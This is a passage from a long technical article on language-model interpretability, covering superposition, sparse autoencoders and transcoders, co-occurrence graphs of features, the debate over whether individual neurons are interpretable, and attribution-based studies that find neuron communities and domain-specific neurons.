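| French | 1 | 0 |
| Recipe | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying the two activations by the entries in that feature's row, adding the products and setting any negative result to zero. On a French text, the units output 1 and 0. The three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the later layer correctly reads 1 for French and 0 for the others. On a French recipe, the units output 0.5 and 0.87, and the layer reads 0.5 for both French and recipe, half the correct value. If all three features are present, both units output zero and the information is lost.

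Superposition therefore works well only for sparse features, which are rarely active and so rarely active together. It also works better with more dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.04, so there is room for thousands of features that hardly interfere. But superposition makes individual neurons hard to interpret. In the example, unit 1 responds to all three features.

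A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways this can happen. In the simplest, the features are at right angles to each other but not lined up with the neurons. This was the case for the two units that carried the mixed signals a and b in the ICA example. There were as many units as signals, and a rotation separated the signals perfectly. A polysemantic neuron is therefore not enough to show that a network has more features than neurons.

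### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the features from the activations. It has two parts. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of strengths f₁, f₂, …, most of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each dᵢ is a learned direction and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

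‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of nonzero strengths)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, the second penalises using many features at once, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. The second term is a count, which has no useful gradient, so in practice designers replace it with a smoother penalty or keep only the k largest strengths. One SAE for the model Gemma-2-2b has about 16,000 features for a vector of 2,304 coordinates, and on average 41 features are active on a token.

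A transcoder has the same structure, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it imitates what the layer computes and doesn't just describe its activations. A skip transcoder also has a linear path from input to output. Like a hidden neuron in an MLP, each transcoder feature has an encoder direction, which determines what the feature responds to, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the output. A transcoder is in effect a wider MLP layer whose hidden neurons are rarely active.

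SAE features are usually active in more consistent contexts than neurons, so they are attractive units to search. But a dictionary of 16,000 features is too long to read through, and many concepts correspond to several related features. Researchers therefore group features much as they group neurons.

### Measuring co-occurrence with the phi coefficient

A feature's strength is zero on most inputs, so it is natural to record only whether the feature is active. Suppose we divide a set of texts into 1,000 blocks. Feature A is active in 100 of them, feature B in 80 and both in 60. Then A is active alone in 40 blocks, B alone in 20, and neither is active in 880. The phi coefficient is

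φ = (both × neither − A alone × B alone) / √(A × not A × B × not B)

Here, phi is (60 × 880 − 40 × 20) / √(100 × 900 × 80 × 920), which is 52,000 / 81,388, or about 0.64. Phi is the Pearson correlation of two variables that can only be 0 or 1.

If the two features were independent, we would expect them to share 8 blocks, a tenth of B's 80. The table compares phi with four other measures of co-occurrence, first for 60 shared blocks and then for 8:

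| Measure | Calculation | 60 shared | 8 shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | (both + neither) / all blocks | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Jaccard | both / either | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Dice | 2 × both / (A + B) | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Overlap | both / the rarer feature | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Phi | as above | 0.64 | 0.00 |

Simple matching is high for almost any two rare features, because both are usually inactive. The overlap coefficient can be high just because one feature is common. A feature active in 900 of the 1,000 blocks would have an overlap of about 0.9 with any rarer, independent feature. Phi is zero for independent features however common they are.

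But phi can understate the link between a rare feature and a common one. If a recipe feature is active in 200 blocks and a garlic feature in only 10 of those, phi is 0.20, even though the garlic feature is never active without the recipe feature. A graph built from phi therefore favours links between features that are about equally common, and may separate a specific concept from the general one that contains it.

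### Lobes of features

Li, Michaud and colleagues used these measures in *The Geometry of Concepts* (2025, first released in 2024) to group the features of the Gemma-2-2b SAE described above, which reads the residual stream at layer 12. They ran the model on 50,000 documents and recorded which features were active in each block of 256 tokens. Two features can therefore co-occur without ever being active on the same token, if both are active in the same block.

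They then applied spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the co-occurrence scores to give each feature a few coordinates, and groups features whose coordinates are close. The researcher chooses the number of groups, which Li and colleagues call lobes. With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split in two, with one part for short messages and dialogue and the other mainly for long scientific papers. The lobes correspond to broad types of document rather than single concepts.

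Li and colleagues wanted to know whether features in the same lobe also lie close together. This question has no meaning for neurons in a layer, which have no positions, but every SAE feature has a decoder direction, and two directions can be close or far apart. They tested it in two ways:

1. They clustered the features a second time, using the cosines between their directions, and measured how well the two sets of clusters agreed. For comparison, they shuffled the labels of the second set. The real agreement was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled one.
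2. They trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction and tested it on features it had not seen. For comparison, they replaced the directions with random ones. The real accuracy was 74 standard deviations higher.

Of the five co-occurrence measures, phi matched the directions best. The result is certainly not luck, but the number of standard deviations mostly reflects the number of features, because with 16,000 of them even a weak relationship would be far above chance. Some relationship is also expected, since two features with similar directions will often respond to some of the same inputs. Shuffling labels or using random directions removes this effect along with every other source of agreement, so these tests can't show how much of the agreement comes from it. Neither test used a network with random weights, from which SAEs can also extract plausible features.

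### The Connectome study and NeuroCogMap

Two studies from 2026 go further and treat the graph of features as a brain. Deng and Jin, in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, used skip transcoders with 16,384 features per MLP layer for two small Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They built a co-activation graph for each layer from one million tokens of educational web text and looked for four properties that neuroscientists have described in the cortex:

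- small-world structure, in which neighbours tend to be linked to each other but any two nodes are only a few steps apart
- modular communities
- scale-free hubs, a few nodes with vastly more links than the rest
- dissociation of structure and function, in which the pattern of joint activity departs from the pattern of physical connections

Both models had all four, with values similar to those of the cortex. The graphs were also roughly fractal at scales smaller than a community. Doubling the size of the boxes used to cover the graph cut the number needed by a factor of about 2.5. Deng and Jin report that the hubs and communities have interpretable meanings, ranging from how words split into tokens to syntax and semantics.

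The abstract doesn't mention a null model, which is needed to interpret the first three properties. Correlation is partly transitive, so a co-activation graph will look clustered and may look modular even without any special organisation. Hubs can appear simply because some features are active often. A feature active on 100,000 of the million tokens will share about 100 of them by chance with a feature active on 1,000. If raw counts determine the links, common features become hubs whatever they represent. A suitable null model would keep each feature's frequency and shuffle the tokens on which it is active.

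Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) used more comparisons in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*. They ran Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B on datasets that test many abilities, then clustered SAE features that responded to similar tasks. They call the clusters parcels, after the parcels neuroscientists divide the cortex into. A parcel can span layers. One that they label "Contradiction Analysis" has features in seven layers and activates when one statement contradicts another.

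Sun and colleagues tried between 10 and 300 parcels and chose 270, which gave the best combined score for the quality of the clusters, the quality of their descriptions and the lack of repetition among them. Since 270 is near the top of that range, they might have chosen more with a wider search. The texts that most activated a parcel resembled each other (average similarity 0.64) more than they resembled those of other parcels (0.43). This was true of every parcel, since the reported test statistic is the highest possible for 270. But they had clustered the features by task, and texts from the same task tend to be alike anyway.

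The other tests are more informative. Sun and colleagues wrote a description of each parcel's function and used it to predict which new examples would activate the parcel. The descriptions predicted this better than three baselines based on random clusters, neurons and keywords. To test whether parcels recur across models, they matched parcels between models and found that these were much more alike in activity and meaning than random ones. Suppressing the parcels linked to an ability also reduced the probability of the correct answer more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. These results show that the parcels carry information about function that random groups of features don't. None of the comparisons included an untrained model, so they can't show how much of this organisation the models learned.

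### The argument that neurons are already clean

All of these studies assume that features are better units than neurons. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this assumption in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped find some of the evidence that first persuaded the field that superposition occurs, and he now thinks he misread it.

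The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that it responds to a V shape common to both. It also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, and round shapes suppress it. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

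Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, it also starts to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, even though "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy" and looks unrelated to it.

The two explanations predict different behavior when a network has too few neurons. Under superposition, it should store unrelated concepts in the same neuron. Under generalization, its neurons should cover broader but still coherent concepts. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports the pattern that generalization predicts. In a small network, one neuron covered many kinds of car, and in a larger one, separate neurons covered specific cars. Improving the architecture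 without changing the size or training data also made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, when almost none had been before. These results are his strongest evidence, but they come from an image model.

For language models, he gives an estimate from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. About 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In recent models, a neuron outputs a = σ(g)u, where g and u are two separate weighted sums of the input. When g is clearly positive, σ(g) is close to g, and

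a ≈ gu = ((g + u)² − (g − u)²) / 4

The activation is therefore strongly positive when g + u is large and strongly negative when g − u is large. These are two different input patterns, so it is reasonable to count them separately.

Cammarata warns readers not to take the 90% too literally. The figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates weakly for steam engines and voyages in general.

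### The replies

Several people at OpenAI praised the essay enthusiastically, but many interpretability researchers were less impressed. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks its definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

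This is a serious objection, because an inventive observer can often find something that unrelated examples have in common. The V shape holds up fairly well, since the new description predicts which other images will activate the neuron. A chain such as "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" is harder to defend. It may explain how the neuron developed, but someone who sees the neuron active still can't tell which of the three is in the text.

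Another dispute is over how large the improvement really is. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who considers the essay important but overstated in some ways, points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. The Hindustan Times gives a closer comparison. It reports that the 1.7% was for GPT-2 XL and that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons from the same model. The margin of error for that sample is about four percentage points. But both the tools and the definition of success have changed since 2023, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better tools.

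A month later, researchers at Goodfire, including Cammarata, published more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has many alternative MLP blocks called experts and uses only some of them on each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of what a neuron contributes therefore comes from its strongest activations, which also tend to be the easiest to describe.

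Tigges and colleagues then sorted each neuron's activations by which earlier components caused them and which later ones used them. Most neurons had a single such mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and checked whether another model could use it:

- It predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, when the alternatives were random texts.
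- It estimated the neuron's activation on each token. Putting these estimates in place of the neuron's strong activations undid 73% of the damage from ablating it, as a share of the most that could be undone.
- It wrote texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The second test is the most demanding, because a vague description would not give the right value for each token. The first is easier than it sounds, because random texts rarely contain anything close to the concept. Tigges and colleagues agree that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

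Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, found further support by looking at what neurons add to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for John the Evangelist. The neuron looks polysemantic from the inputs that activate it, but its effect on the output is to promote the word "John" in both cases.

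In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So a neuron can be meaningful without being the best available detector of a concept.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

If neurons are good units, a method that searches for better units should sometimes find the neurons again. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested this on 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

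Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but are active more than ten times as often as other features. In the late layers of the smallest Gemma model, they made up 6% of the dictionary and accounted for 58% of all feature activations. In the late layers of the largest, they made up 37% of the dictionary and accounted for 83% of activations. They were active about a third as often as the neurons they matched, so a neuron feature behaves much like a neuron with its weak activations removed. This fits the finding by Tigges and colleagues that strong activations matter most.

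Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders twice from different random starting points and counted the features that appeared in both runs:

| Features in the dictionary | Found in both runs | Neuron features | Neuron features found in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

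In the smallest dictionary, 94% of neuron features recurred, compared with about 9% of other features. In the largest, only about 1% of other features recurred. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that neuron features may be the only consistent structure that transcoders learn from the layer. The table doesn't fully support this, because about half of the recurring features in the largest dictionary were not neuron features. But it does show that most of a large dictionary changes from one training run to the next.

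This is a problem for graphs of features, because if retraining would change most of the nodes, it might change the communities too. A community could still survive if the new features divided the same topic differently, but a researcher would have to check by training a second dictionary and repeating the search.

Transcoders still reproduce an MLP layer's output more accurately than its 50 or so strongest neurons do. Those neurons preserved the model's predictions better, but only after Shabalin and Piotrowski had trained a linear map to correct their combined output. Transcoders are also much better at representing narrow concepts. Of 1,500 two-word phrases, 76% had a transcoder feature whose strongest activation was on that phrase, while almost none had such a neuron. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many more neurons because it uses experts, 20% of the phrases had one.

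Neuron features were rare in the early layers and became common only about halfway through the model. The earlier sparse-probing study likewise found its dedicated neurons in the middle layers. Even in late layers, neurons had mixed meanings when Shabalin and Piotrowski included weaker activations. The evidence therefore supports treating strong activations in middle and late layers as meaningful, but there is much less evidence for treating early layers or weak activations this way.

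### How the choice of unit affects the groups

If concepts are directions that don't line up with neurons, any grouping of neurons depends on the coordinate system. In the ICA example, the two units were correlated whenever the signals had unequal variances. Rotating the activations so that each signal has its own axis makes the correlation zero. The rotation preserves the information in the activations, but it removes the link from the correlation graph.

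How arbitrary the coordinates are depends on where in the network a researcher records. Once we fold the scaling in a typical transformer's normalisation steps into the matrices that read from and write to the residual stream, we can rotate the stream and adjust those matrices without changing the function the model computes. The architecture therefore gives the stream's individual coordinates no special role, although training can produce outliers at particular ones. But rotating the hidden neurons would change what the layer computes, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately.

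The new evidence in favour of neurons applies only to hidden neurons, so it doesn't support the groups that Liu and colleagues found among MLP and block outputs, or the communities that Fernando and Guitchounts found in the residual stream. To support those groups, researchers need separate evidence that the coordinates are meaningful, or a method that gives the same answer after a rotation. The modules that Yu and colleagues found among hidden neurons are better supported, though most of their neurons' activations may be too weak to matter.

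If hidden neurons have clear meanings, the natural next step is to group them, because a single neuron rarely performs a whole task. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Nanda's worry about completeness, reported by the Hindustan Times, also concerns combinations of neurons. A neuron with a harmless meaning could contribute to a harmful plan when active with certain others, so a list of each neuron's meaning would not reveal the plan. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) therefore looks for groups of hidden neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by linking neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions.

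## Grouping neurons by their joint effect on the output

Neurons that are active at the same time may not affect the same predictions. A neuron for cooking and a neuron for French may both be active throughout a French recipe, but only the French one is likely to matter when the model chooses between "le" and "la". Co-active neurons can also have opposite effects, with one raising the probability of a word and the other lowering it. Some researchers therefore link neurons that affect the same predictions, using attribution to estimate each neuron's effect.

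### From activation to estimated effect

The simplest attribution score is activation times gradient. For a prediction of the next token, let h be a neuron's activation and p the probability that the model gives to its most likely next token. Then

score = | h · ∂ log p / ∂h |

The gradient is the change in log p per unit of activation. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.01. Its score is 0.03, so removing it would lower the probability by about 3%. Another neuron has an activation of only 0.5 but a gradient of 0.8. Its score is 0.4, and removing it would lower the probability by about a third.

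The estimate is unreliable when the effect of an activation is far from linear. If the model is nearly certain of the next token, small changes hardly affect log p, so every neuron scores low, even if removing several together would change the prediction. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between a baseline and the actual activation, but each point requires another pass through the model. A newer method, RelP, needs only one pass. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant, fixed at its value for the current input, and computes the gradient of this simplified network.

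Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two methods on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They measured the difference between the logits of the two verbs, kept only the neurons with the highest attribution, and set the rest to their average activations. They then computed

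faithfulness = (D_group − D_none) / (D_all − D_none)

Here D_all is the difference in the intact model, D_none is the difference with every neuron ablated, and D_group is the difference with only the group intact. If these are 5, 1 and 4.6, faithfulness is 0.9. Completeness uses the same formula, but D_group is measured with the group ablated and every other neuron intact. A perfect group has a faithfulness of 1, because it is enough to produce the behaviour, and a completeness of 0, because the other neurons can't produce the behaviour without it.

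With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 hidden neurons came close to perfect on both measures. (The same neuron at two token positions counts as two.) With integrated gradients, groups of hidden neurons could be about 100 times smaller than groups of MLP output coordinates, the units in which Liu and colleagues found their functional networks. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that mapped the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

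In these experiments, the researchers chose the behaviour in advance, as they would with a localiser. Researchers can also use attribution to find groups without choosing a behaviour first, by computing it for millions of predictions and looking for neurons that are repeatedly important for the same predictions.

### Linking neurons across ten million prompts

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Igor Shilov and colleagues at Goodfire ran such a search on Llama 3.1 8B. Their procedure has five steps:

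1. Collect ten million prompts, half from educational web pages and a quarter each from Wikipedia and mathematical text. Add about 500,000 prompts chosen for behaviours that are likely to depend on few neurons.
2. Score every hidden neuron at the last token of each prompt, using activation times gradient, and list the top five in each of the first 30 layers.
3. For every pair of neurons, count the prompts that list both, and convert the count to a z-score, which measures how far it exceeds the number expected by chance.
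4. Link the pairs that share at least five prompts and have a z-score of at least 8. Divide the graph into communities with the Leiden algorithm at six different resolutions, and pool the results.
5. Test the communities on another ten million prompts.

Shilov and colleagues left out the last two layers because predictions there seemed to depend on more neurons at once. They also removed 17 "always on" neurons, which were on the list for more than 20% of prompts, and kept only communities of up to 128 neurons.

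As in graphs of features, the neurons that make the list most often will share many prompts by chance, and the z-score corrects for this. Suppose two neurons each make the list on 1% of the ten million prompts, or 100,000 prompts. If they were independent, they would both make the list on about 1% of 1% of the prompts, which is 1,000. The standard deviation of this count is about √1,000, or 32. If they actually share 1,300 prompts, the z-score is (1,300 − 1,000)/32, or about 9.5, and the pair gets a link. Shilov and colleagues describe their z-score only in words, so their exact formula may differ slightly.

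An association can have a high z-score and still be weak. The two neurons in the example share only 1.3% of their prompts, and their phi coefficient is 0.003. The resolution of the Leiden algorithm acts as a second filter, because a community raises the score that Leiden maximises only if the average link between its members exceeds the resolution. At the lowest resolution used, 32, two neurons like these would have to share about 2,000 prompts to form a community of their own. At the highest, 1,024, they would have to share about 33,000, a third of each neuron's total.

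Before the search, the researchers checked their attribution score on 28 neurons in layer 18 that Sheridan Feucht and colleagues had already identified as carrying out addition. When they ranked the layer's neurons by average attribution on addition problems, the top 40 included 17 of the 28. On questions that involve adding days of the week, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 known neurons.

### Testing whether a group is necessary and sufficient

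Neurons that often matter on the same prompts may still matter for separate reasons. Shilov and colleagues therefore ablated each community and measured the change in the model's predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, where p is a token's probability before the ablation and q is its probability afterwards. The divergence is zero if the probabilities don't change. If a token had probability 1 before the ablation, a divergence of 0.2 means that its probability fell to about 0.82, and a divergence of 0.7 means that it fell to about 0.5.

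A community explains a prompt if it passes three tests in the same set of layers:

- **Community necessity:** setting the community's neurons to zero causes a divergence of at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency:** setting all other hidden neurons in those layers to zero, apart from the always-on ones, causes a divergence of at most 0.2.
- **Layer necessity:** setting all hidden neurons in those layers to zero, apart from the always-on ones, causes a divergence of at least 0.7.

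Without the layer test, the sufficiency test would be too easy to pass. Some layers contribute little to a given prediction, and any group of neurons would be "sufficient" in a layer that the prediction doesn't depend on.

A sufficient community can replace only certain MLP layers at one token position, while the attention modules and the other MLP layers still work normally. If a community's neurons lie in six layers, the researchers can test 21 runs of neighbouring layers from that list, and the community passes if any one of them succeeds. The results therefore need a comparison with random groups.

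### Six neurons that make "an" precede a vowel

One community makes the model follow the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. It passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of these ended in "an". This shows that the community is specific to "an", but not that the model uses it whenever "an" appears. To find out, Shilov and colleagues took 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed on them. They tested its six neurons in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, which have 86,016 hidden neurons in total. The table gives the median divergence and the average change in the probability of the model's original top word, which was 0.57 on average:

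| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Divergence | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six community neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the community and the always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Ablating six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model predicted "essential" with a probability of 0.75. Without the six neurons, its top prediction was "crucial". The ablated model still completed a few set expressions correctly. For instance, it predicted "example" after "to give you an".

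The sufficiency result is especially convincing because an unnatural internal state might explain why zeroing neurons damages a prediction, but not why a prediction survives after the researchers zeroed more than 86,000 of them. Removing the six neurons also did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in their layers. Some of the other neurons may favour words that start with a consonant, which would harm the prediction when the six are not there to counteract them.

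Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 possible subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts, ablating everything else in the six layers apart from the always-on neurons. Some of the results were:

| Community neurons kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Only the layer 14 neuron | 0.68 |
| Only the layer 5 and layer 14 neurons | 0.07 |
| Only the layer 5 and layer 12 neurons | about 0.2 |
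| All except the layer 5 and layer 14 neurons | 0.65 |
| All except the layer 5, 12 and 14 neurons | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron produces most of the group's effect when all the others are removed, yet removing only that neuron barely changes the output. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. Each neuron contributes to the same outcome, some more than others, and the outcome stays the same as long as enough contributions remain. A researcher who ablated the neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

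Redundant voting resembles the tolerance to damage that Hebb wanted cell assemblies to explain, but not every community has this redundancy. In a community of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. How the members of most communities interact is also unclear. Neurons in different layers can affect each other, unlike those in the same layer, so some communities may compute something in successive steps. Others may just add the same signal repeatedly.

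### Phrases, suppressed words and a few concepts

At least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. A single community passed in four or more layers at once on 8.7% of prompts, and in twelve or more on 3.3%. Very small communities account for much of this, as those with at most 16 neurons explained at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

As a random baseline, Shilov and colleagues swapped neurons between communities in the same layer, which kept each community's size and layers the same. In a smaller run with a million prompts, the real communities explained 9.9% of held-out prompts and the shuffled ones explained 2.9%. The shuffled communities therefore matched almost a third of the real ones' coverage, perhaps because one powerful neuron is sometimes enough on its own. The rest of the coverage depends on which neurons are grouped together.

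In the same run, the researchers also tried listing the neurons with the highest activations instead of the highest attributions. The resulting communities explained only 2.5–2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled ones. Standardising the activations first, as a correlation does, didn't help. Listing neurons by gradient alone gave 6.3%. The comparison somewhat favours attribution, because the tests also measure effects on the output. But it is the most direct evidence that groups of strongly active neurons often don't work together.

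To see what the communities do, Shilov and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-terra examples of the predictions before and after ablation for 5,281 communities from one resolution. It assigned each community to a class. The middle column gives each class's share of the prompts that these communities explain:

| What the communities do | Share of prompts | Share of communities |
|---|---|---|
| Complete common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
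| Suppress particular words | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Handle formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Handle grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Complete partly written words | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Promote the vocabulary of a topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieve or compute an answer | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

A typical phrase community promotes "each" only where the phrase "each other" fits. A typical suppression community lowers the probability of one word, such as "fraction", that the model would otherwise predict too often. Grammar communities are few but widely used. One with nine neurons selects "is" or "are" after "there". A separate community of 42 neurons handles multiplication. Given "799 = 17 x", the model correctly predicts 47 with the community intact and 43 without it.

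Only the topic communities, such as those that promote the vocabulary of football or abstract algebra, look much like groups that represent a concept. The others carry out a function, usually a narrow one. This is partly because the method measures effects only on the next token, so it would miss a neuron that represents a concept needed several sentences later.

Shilov and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. They scored and ablated neurons only at the last token, so in "2+5=" they would miss neurons that read the operands at earlier positions. Leiden assigns each neuron to only one community at each resolution. The communities depend on the data and the resolution, and common behaviours are easier to find than rare ones. The 10.3% is therefore not an upper limit on how often small groups explain a prediction. The labels may also be wrong or too broad, since a language model assigned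 them.

### Separate neurons for language and reasoning

The communities this unsupervised search found are mostly small and specialised. Han and colleagues at MIT used attribution to look for much broader groups, by testing whether tasks that rely on the same brain network in humans also rely on the same neurons in a language model. Their 46 tasks covered language (eight tasks), physical reasoning (nine), social reasoning (nine) and formal reasoning (20), which includes arithmetic, logic and computer code. They tested six models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters.

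Each task consists of minimal pairs, two versions of a problem that differ in one detail and have different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", for example, and "The key on the table" with "is". For each pair, attribution patching gives every hidden neuron the score

attribution = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient

The gradient is taken of the difference between the two answers' logits. The score estimates how much that difference would change if the neuron took its activation from the other version. A neuron with the same activation on both versions scores zero, even if the model couldn't answer without it. This removes neurons that only support the model's general operation, and any others that do the same thing on both versions.

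Han and colleagues added up the scores for each task and took the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap of two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two lists of 2,000 neurons would therefore share about 460 neurons within a domain and about 120 across domains. Random lists would share about two. The domains are largely separate but have some important neurons in common.

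The researchers also had an algorithm sort the tasks into four clusters using only the overlaps. The clusters matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match.

They then tested the neurons' effects by taking the top neurons for one task and ablating them during a different task. Instead of setting the activations to zero, they replaced them with the activations from the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when both tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The results by domain were:

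| Domain of the ablated neurons | Drop in the same domain | Drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Formal reasoning strongly influences the overall average because pairs of its 20 tasks make up about two thirds of all same-domain pairs. If the four domains counted equally, the average drop within a domain would be about 19 points. Several of the formal tasks are also very similar, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words.

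The replacement activations make the model seem more dependent on these neurons than it is, because they push it towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues replaced the activations in Qwen2.5-32B with averages instead, the drop fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points for formal reasoning, from 19.6 to 6.2 for language, from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning and from 5.6 to 1.9 for social reasoning. The drops in other domains were still smaller, at 0.6 points each. So the neurons are specialised, but the model can often answer correctly without them, perhaps because other neurons do the same work.

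The separation is also clearest among the most important neurons. Within-domain overlap was 5.4 times cross-domain overlap for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%.

### Ruling out shared vocabulary

Tasks in the same domain use similar words, so their neurons might overlap because the tasks share subject matter rather than reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this in two ways.

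They ran the same analysis on GPT-2 Small, which can do most of the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks. It answered both versions of a reasoning problem correctly less than 10% of the time, and usually preferred the same answer to both. Its within-domain overlap was 2.7 times its cross-domain overlap, but without the language tasks the ratio fell to 1.6 and was of borderline significance. The materials alone therefore don't produce the full pattern. However, GPT-2 differs from the other models in size and training as well as ability, and attribution patching has little to measure when a model hardly distinguishes the two versions.

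They also clustered the tasks by how similar their prompts were, using four measures. The best measure, based on sentence embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a sentence), matched the four domains with an index of 0.39, and one based on shared vocabulary reached 0.12, compared with 0.78 for the neurons. In a regression, tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. The effect was 0.38 standard deviations after controlling for vocabulary, but only 0.14 after controlling for sentence embeddings, so similar meaning may account for much of it.

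The prompt format may account for some of the rest. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a new case. Neurons that help the model follow this template could appear on all seven lists. Presenting the physical and social problems in the same format would test whether the two domains remain separate.

The language result is the clearest. Ablating the neurons for language tasks lowered accuracy in other domains by less than half a point, a separation that the localiser experiments had not shown. In one example, Qwen2.5-32B made spelling and grammar errors in an otherwise correct answer about an ageing rubber band after the top 5% of its language neurons were ablated. Ablating physical reasoning neurons produced a grammatical answer with the wrong physics.

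But a model must still process the meaning of a written question to answer it correctly. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token before the answer, and most of their language tasks test the choice of a grammatical form. Their "language" neurons therefore probably help the model choose the right form of a word, while other neurons, or attention modules, process the question's meaning. People with aphasia can lose comprehension as well as grammar, so the similarity is only partial.

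### A study that found weak localisation

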